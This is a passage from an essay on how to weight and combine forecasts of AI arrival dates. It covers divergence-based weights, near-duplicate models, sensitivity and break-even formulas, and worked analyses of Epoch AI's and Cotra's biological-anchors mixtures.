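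This happened because the best forecaster kept changing. In July 2021, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The trained methods increased its weight, but it kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and within weeks it had the worst score. The same happened with another model in the Omicron wave. For deaths, a few teams were consistently good, so past performance was a reliable guide. An AI forecaster has far fewer scored predictions than these researchers had, and the acceleration of late 2026 suggests that the ranking of AI models may be no more stable than the ranking for cases was.

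Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They show that the usual way of producing combinations leaves statistical tests with little power to detect a real improvement, which favours the simple average. More efficient estimation can avoid the problem, they show. This may explain many ties between the two approaches, but it is hard to see how it could explain a loss as large as the one for COVID-19 cases. Under either explanation, anyone with a short record can't tell whether their estimated weights improve on the simple average.

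*Forecast combinations* recommends the simple average when historical data are limited or the process is likely to change, and both conditions apply to AI timelines. This is a reason not to trust weights calculated from a handful of proxies, but it doesn't make equal weights correct. The studies behind the advice mostly combined forecasts that someone had already judged worth including. We can still justify giving a model a low weight if we think it rests on a mistaken assumption.

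### Divergence-based weights

A compromise is to start near a default and let the data pull the weights away from it as they accumulate. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, proposes such a method. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_k w_k\log\frac{w_k}{w_k^{op}}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i),\qquad w_k^{op}=\frac{e^{-op_k}}{\sum_j e^{-op_j}}.$$

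The second sum is the mixture's log score on the data, as in stacking, except that each model has been fitted to the same data it is scored on. To correct for this, the analyst estimates each model's *optimism*, $op_k$, which is how much better its total log score is on the data used to fit it than it would be on new data. Vassend estimates it by fitting each model to four-fifths of the data at a time and predicting the remaining fifth. Models with less optimism get larger default weights $w_k^{op}$. The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen weights from these defaults, and penalizes moving away from them.

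The penalty doesn't grow with the number of observations, while the log score does. The defaults therefore dominate in small samples and the data in large ones. The example of two models and four data points from the previous section shows the effect. If neither model has parameters to fit, both have zero optimism and default weights of one half. Model 1 then gets these weights:

| Data | BMA | Stacking | Divergence-based |
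|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | undefined | 50% |
| First point only | 80% | 100% | 72% |
| All four points | 67% | 66% | 59% |
| Same pattern ten times over | 99.9% | 66% | 65% |

Stacking puts all the weight on a single model after one observation, whereas the divergence-based weights stay moderate throughout and approach the stacking weights as the data grow.

Vassend tested the method on a simulated linear regression and several real datasets. He reports that it predicted as well as or better than both stacking and weights based on information criteria, especially in small samples, and that its weights were more stable. Stacking did poorly on small datasets even with an added penalty against extreme weights. Strengthening the new method's penalty helped a little in small samples but hurt in larger ones. Replacing the optimism-based defaults with equal weights made the predictions much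 worse.

The results support using the method when there are a few dozen observations of the quantity of interest. There are none for an arrival date, so the method returns its defaults. An analyst could apply it to proxies, where it would reduce the error caused by a short record. It can't help when the models predict the same values for the proxies but different dates, as the two accounts of task length do.

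### Near-duplicate models

Equal weights share a weakness with equal priors in BMA, which is that near-copies of a model raise its share. The invented models A and B gave probabilities of 90% and 10% for arrival by the start of 2036, so their equal mixture gives 50%. If two other groups publish close copies of A, equal weights on the four models give about 70%. With nine versions of A and one of B, they give about 82%.

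Stacking largely avoids this problem, but it needs data. Without data, the analyst can still consider how different the models are. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the mixture gives probability p and the outcome is y, then

$$(p-y)^2=\sum_k w_k(p_k-y)^2-\sum_k w_k(p_k-p)^2.$$

The mixture's score, where lower is better, is the average of the models' scores minus their disagreement. An analyst who expects all the models to score equally well should therefore choose the weights that maximise the disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this for a family of scoring rules. If the versions of A have a combined weight of W, the disagreement is 0.8²W(1 − W), which is largest when W is one half, so the versions should share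 a total weight of one half, however many there are.

Climate scientists have to deal with this on a larger scale. Research centres borrow code from each other and contribute several versions of the same model to international comparisons, so a plain average favours the largest families. One scheme that they use gives model i a weight proportional to

$$w_i\propto\frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}.$$

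$D_i$ is the distance between the model's simulation and past observations, such as temperature records, so the numerator is larger for more skilful models. $S_{ij}$ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. Each identical copy adds 1 to the denominator and a very different model adds almost nothing, so the denominator is roughly the number of versions of a model. With three identical models and one unrelated model of equal skill, the copies get one-sixth each and the fourth model gets one half, as they should under the Brier score argument. If the fourth model's error $D_i$ equals $\sigma_D$ while the copies fit the observations perfectly, its share falls to 27%.

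The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how strict the scheme is about skill and similarity. Climate scientists can test a value of $\sigma_D$ by treating one model's output as if it were the real climate and checking how well a weighted average of the others predicts its future. A known drawback is that the formula penalises two models for being similar even when they are similar because both are right.

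Forecasters of AI milestones would have to measure similarity differently. From 2019 to 2025, the simple trend and the compute-based account of task length have almost identical outputs, so a distance based on past data would make them look like copies, even though their forecasts differ by seven years. Similar arrival dates aren't a reliable sign of copying either, since methods that use different data can reach the same date. Shared assumptions and inputs are a better guide. Kwa's simple model, for instance, drew heavily on the AI Futures Model. In a mixture of these two models and an unrelated third, equal weights would give the related pair 67%. Treating the two as exact copies would give the pair 50%, and setting the similarity term in the formula to 0.5 would give 57%. The forecaster has to choose the similarity by judgment, and using equal weights amounts to choosing zero.

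## How far the combined arrival date moves when the weights change

People who forecast AI still have to set most of their weights by judgment, so users of a combined forecast need to know how much different weights would have changed it. The change in the probability of arrival by a fixed date can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The effect on the median arrival date is harder to predict, because a small change in the weights sometimes moves the median by years.

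### Two sensitivity formulas

Suppose an analyst moves a share ε of the weight from model k to model j and leaves the other weights alone. Only two terms of the mixture change, so the probability of arrival by year t changes by

$$\Delta F(t)=\varepsilon\,\big(F_j(t)-F_k(t)\big).$$

The invented models A and B give probabilities of 90% and 10% for arrival by the start of 2036. Moving ten percentage points of weight from A to B lowers the mixture's probability for that date by eight points, whatever the weights were before. The change cannot exceed the amount of weight moved, and it is small for dates to which the two models give similar probabilities.

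The median m is the date at which the mixture reaches 50%. After the move, it has to satisfy

$$F(m)+\varepsilon\,\big(F_j(m)-F_k(m)\big)=\tfrac12.$$

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

$$\frac{dm}{d\varepsilon}=-\frac{F_j(m)-F_k(m)}{f(m)},$$

where f is the mixture's density. The same formula works for any other quantile, with its date in place of m.

With equal weights on A and B, the median is the start of 2036 and the density there is 0.058 per year. Moving one percentage point of weight from A to B delays the median by 0.01 × 0.8/0.058 years, or about seven weeks. With 40% on A and 60% on B, the median is 2040. All of model A's probability falls before then, so the density is 0.01 per year and the same one-point move delays the median by ten months.

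The effect is larger when the models' distributions barely overlap. For the two bell-shaped models from the discussion of variance, centred on 2030 and 2045, the median falls in 2032 with 55% of the weight on the earlier model and in 2041 with 45%. The probability of arrival by mid-2037 changes only from 55% to 45%. The median jumps because the mixture has almost no density between the two humps, so a shift of a few points of probability moves it across the whole gap. At exactly equal weights, the formula gives a rate of 5.4 years per percentage point. But the density rises so steeply on either side that a full point moves the median by only about two years, so the formula is reliable only for very small changes.

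### Early and late quantiles

At early dates, the slow models have contributed almost nothing, so the mixture's probability is roughly the fastest model's probability times its weight. At late dates, the fast models have used up their probability, and nearly all of what remains belongs to the slowest:

$$1-F(t)\approx w_{\text{slow}}\,\big(1-F_{\text{slow}}(t)\big).$$

A slow model with a modest weight can therefore determine the 90% quantile on its own. If its weight is 20% and every other model has finished, the mixture reaches 90% at the slow model's median. These are the years in which mixtures of A and B reach three quantiles:

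| Weight on model A | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2028 | 2033 | 2066 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2036 | 2078 |
| 25% | 2030 | 2050 | 2082 |

Cutting model A's weight from 75% to 25% moves the 10% quantile by only about two years, and the other two quantiles by about 16 years. The 10% quantile depends mainly on the probability model A gives to the late 2020s, so an error in that model would move it more than an error in the weights.

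The same pattern appears in the Automated Coder forecasts that the AI Futures Project's three forecasters published in August 2026. Any mixture of the three has a 10% quantile between January and June 2027, a median between November 2027 and January 2030, and a 90% quantile between April 2030 and October 2070. The choice of weights therefore hardly matters to a planner preparing for early arrival, but a planner who needs the date by which arrival is 90% likely could get answers 40 years apart.

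### Epoch AI's mixture under eight sets of weights

In 2023, Epoch AI combined its five models using the average of its staff's weights, but it also published the weights of all eight respondents. Applying each set to the models' published probabilities gives eight different mixtures. This calculation doesn't use Epoch AI's fitted curves, and it rescales two sets of weights whose totals are one percentage point off 100% because of rounding.

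| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 7% | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 7% | 38% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 7% | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 6% | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 6% | 28% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 7% | 26% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 5% | 16% | 33% |

Changing only the weights moves the probability of transformative AI between 16% and 41% by 2050, and between 33% and 69% by 2100. Three respondents have medians before 2100, at about 2066, 2072 and 2078 if we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures. The other five have medians after 2100, and respondent 5's may be centuries later. The team's combined median still falls just before 2100.

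Nearly all of this variation comes from the weight given to biological anchors. The table is in order of that weight, and the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 follow the same order. Epoch AI attributes the split to how strongly respondents preferred models built on details of AI development to models built on historical base rates. How a respondent divided the remaining weight among the three slowest models made little difference, because those models all give probabilities of 8–11% by 2050 and 15–21% by 2100.

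The probability of arrival by 2030 hardly moves because all five models gave low figures for that date. This doesn't show that the estimate is reliable, since a test that varies only the weights can't detect an error that the models share.

The slow models matter most for late dates. With the published average weights, the combined probability of no arrival by 2100 is 49%. The three slowest models contribute 38 of those 49 percentage points, although they have less than half the weight. This is why the combined 90% quantile in Epoch AI's curves is as late as 3022.

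### Break-even weights

A reader who doesn't know what weights to use can instead work out which weights would change the conclusion. With two models, the mixture reaches a probability c by year t when the weight on the faster model is

$$w^*=\frac{c-F_{\text{slow}}(t)}{F_{\text{fast}}(t)-F_{\text{slow}}(t)}.$$

Biological anchors gave a 78% probability that AI arrives by 2100, and semi-informative priors gave 20%. The median of their mixture falls by 2100 only if biological anchors get a weight of at least (50 − 20)/(78 − 20), or about 52%. Reserving 10% of the total weight for a residual hypothesis under which AI doesn't arrive this century raises that minimum to 61% of the remaining weight.

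When all five models are combined and the other four keep their published proportions to one another, the break-even weight on biological anchors is 48%. Epoch AI's average weight was 50%, so lowering it by just over two percentage points would change whether the combined median fell in this century or a later one. Staff members' individual weights differed by as much as 69 points.

Decisions rarely depend on the median, so it makes more sense to choose c and t to fit the decision. Suppose an office would fund a safety programme only if the chance of arrival by 2050 were above 20%. It would go ahead under seven of the eight sets of weights, so the staff's disagreement would hardly matter. If the threshold were 30%, it would go ahead under only three, and would have good reason to investigate biological anchors further before deciding.

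### Uncertainty about the weights themselves

A forecaster who gives a model a weight of 50% may feel that 30% or 70% would have been just as reasonable. Under the rules of probability, this doubt is not a valid reason to widen the combined distribution.

Let the weights be uncertain quantities $W_1,\dots,W_K$. For any particular values of them, the probability of arrival by time t is $\sum_k W_kF_k(t)$. The forecaster's overall probability is the expected value of that sum, and since the models' probabilities are fixed numbers,

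$$P(T\le t)=E\Big[\sum_k W_kF_k(t)\Big]=\sum_k E[W_k]\,F_k(t).$$

When the weights are uncertain, the combined distribution depends only on their averages. A forecaster who is certain that the weight on model A should be 50% and one who thinks 25% and 75% equally likely must therefore publish the same distribution, with the same variance.

Epoch AI's figures follow this rule. The eight probabilities for 2100 average 52%, and applying the plain average of the eight sets of weights once also gives 52%. (The published averages give 51% because they put 0.50 on biological anchors, while the individual weights average 0.52.)

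The rule applies to probabilities, not medians. If the weight on model A is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, the two possible medians are 2050 and 2033, which average to about 2042, but the forecaster's median is still 2036. The rule also fails for combination methods that aren't linear in the weights, such as the geometric mean of odds.

The range across weights is still worth publishing. Readers who trust the models differently from the forecaster can use it to see how much that difference matters. It also indicates how far the forecast could move if someone found good evidence for one of the models, which helps a planner decide whether to pay for more research. But a planner who has accepted the forecaster's average weights should use 52% for 2100 in a cost calculation and should not treat the range of 33% to 69% as an extra source of risk.

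### Moving weight between horizon lengths

The biological anchors model is itself a mixture, so its weights can be tested the same way. Cotra gave the three horizon anchors a combined weight of 65%. The effect of changing these weights depends on each anchor's probability of arrival by a given date, which a simplified version of her model can approximate.

In this version, each anchor's requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on Cotra's median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Her trends for hardware and spending let a developer afford about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, 10³² in 2050 and 10³⁶ in 2100. Algorithms improve at her separate rates for each anchor until they reach her limits. With her weights, the result is 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 79% by 2100, close to the 8%, 47% and 78% from her full calculation. For 2050, the anchors' separate probabilities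 are:

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Affordable by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 98% |
| Short Horizon | 20% | 84% |
| Genome | 10% | 69% |
| Medium Horizon | 30% | 57% |
| Long Horizon | 15% | 25% |
| Evolution | 10% | 7% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from Long Horizon to Short Horizon adds 0.1 × (84 − 25), or about six percentage points, to the combined probability. Epoch AI's visual summary of the report mistakenly swaps Cotra's weights for these two anchors, giving Long Horizon 20% and Short Horizon 15%. Using the swapped weights would lower the combined probability by about three points.

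Larger moves have these effects:

| Change to the weights | Combined probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| All 65% on Short Horizon | 67% |
| All 65% on Medium Horizon | 49% |
| All 65% on Long Horizon | 29% |
| One-third on Long Horizon and the cheaper anchors together | 24% |

The last row lowers the combined weight of those five anchors from Cotra's 80% to one-third, a figure she could imagine someone defending. It reduces their weights in proportion, gives the difference to Evolution, and keeps the 10% for "none of these". This halves the probability of arrival by 2050.

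The table also helps reconcile two opposite assessments of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that removing every anchor except Medium Horizon barely changed the estimates. Rose Hadshar, who tested the model with other people's forecasts, wrote that it was very sensitive to the distribution of compute requirements. Both are right, because Medium Horizon is near the middle of the set. Concentrating the weight there removes roughly equal amounts from both sides, but moving it to one end changes the result a lot.

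Cotra also published conservative and aggressive scenarios. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique from 2022, lists their results:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

This spread reflects changes in other assumptions as well as in the weights. The conservative forecast, for example, assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost 300 million dollars instead of a billion. Cotra described the medians as the most conservative and most aggressive she found plausible, but she didn't attach a probability to the range between them, so it isn't a confidence interval.

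### Weights compared with parameters and pooling rules

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn moved weight from the Genome and Evolution anchors to the other four, and his best-guess median was about 2036 instead of 2052. An aggressive version of his model, with 40% on Short Horizon and 16% on Lifetime, gave about 2032. In both versions he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller AI, so the earlier dates can't be attributed to the weights alone.

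Putting only Hobbhahn's weights into the simplified model roughly separates their effect from that of his other changes. His best-guess weights bring the median forward by three or four years out of a total of 16, and his aggressive weights by about ten out of 20. Much of the rest comes from the assumed size of the AI. Cotra assumed that it would use ten times as much computation per second as a brain, while Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third as much as a brain. In her formula, a smaller AI takes less computation to run during training and also needs less training experience, so this change alone reduces the requirement of every horizon anchor about 500-fold. By December 2023, Hobbhahn thought that even his aggressive version had been too slow.

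A cleaner test changes the parameters and holds the weights fixed. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute into Cotra's model, keeping her anchors and weights. The superforecasters expected hardware to get cheaper more slowly than Cotra did. They also expected spending on the largest training run to take 8.4 years to double, more than three times as long as she assumed. With their median forecasts, the probability by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median arrival date moved from 2050 to about 2090. This 26-point fall is larger than the 21-point fall from moving all the horizon weight to Long Horizon, and about equal to the fall from using the lowest figure Cotra thought defensible for Long Horizon and the hypotheses that need less compute.

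The superforecasters' inputs were poor forecasts. By 2023, spending had already passed their figure for the end of 2024. A table that varies only the weights shows neither their error nor Cotra's error about algorithms, because both affect every anchor at once. The growth factor in the AI Futures Model, which could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, is another input of this kind.

Epoch AI warned that its combined dates were sensitive to the weights "and even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". Its own data support this only for some pooling rules. Switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result for 2050 by five points and leaves the result for 2100 unchanged, whereas the staff's different weights moved these probabilities by 25 and 36 points. Averaging the models' median dates has a much larger effect on the combined median. One model's median is later than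 3000 and two more are later than 2100. Even if these three are counted as 3000, 2100 and 2100, the average is 2102, and the actual average could be centuries later.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* also found that the effect of the combination rule can depend on how the analyst fills in missing dates. It fitted a curve to each of three forecasts (an expert survey, biological anchors and semi-informative priors), then combined them by two rules. With lognormal curves, the two rules gave 8% and 19% by 2036. With log-uniform curves, which spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, they gave 18% and 19%. All four results for 2100 were between 74% and 80%. Publishing more points from each original distribution would make the choice of curve much less important.

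### What a forecaster should publish

A combined median with no further detail can't be checked or adapted by readers who would have chosen other weights. A useful publication would include:

- each component model's probability of arrival by the same set of fixed dates, for the same event, with any chance that it never happens
- the weights, the question they answer, and each person's weights before rescaling
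- the residual hypothesis, with its weight and its own probabilities for those dates
- the combined probability by each date, and its range over the weights that the forecaster considers defensible
- the break-even weight for any conclusion that readers are likely to act on
- the effect of changing each important parameter with the weights held fixed, and of using another pooling rule.

The component probabilities are the most valuable item because any reader can use them to calculate a new mixture in a minute. Probabilities by fixed dates are better than medians for comparing sets of weights, since they change linearly with the weights and never jump.

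Epoch AI published most of this in 2023, including the code, which makes it possible to recalculate its result. It didn't publish the staff's unrescaled answers, so readers can't tell how much probability the staff would have left for "none of these". Cotra released her code and spreadsheets, so readers can change one weight or parameter at a time.

Weights should also represent what the forecaster says they represent. Besides his two adapted versions, Hobbhahn published a personal forecast with a median of about 2041. He warned readers to ignore its anchor weights because he had adjusted them to allow for pandemics, wars and other things the model left out. He was right to warn them, but it would have been better to state those doubts as a residual hypothesis. Someone who disagreed about the chance of a war could then have changed that number without also changing the estimate of how much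 compute an AI needs.
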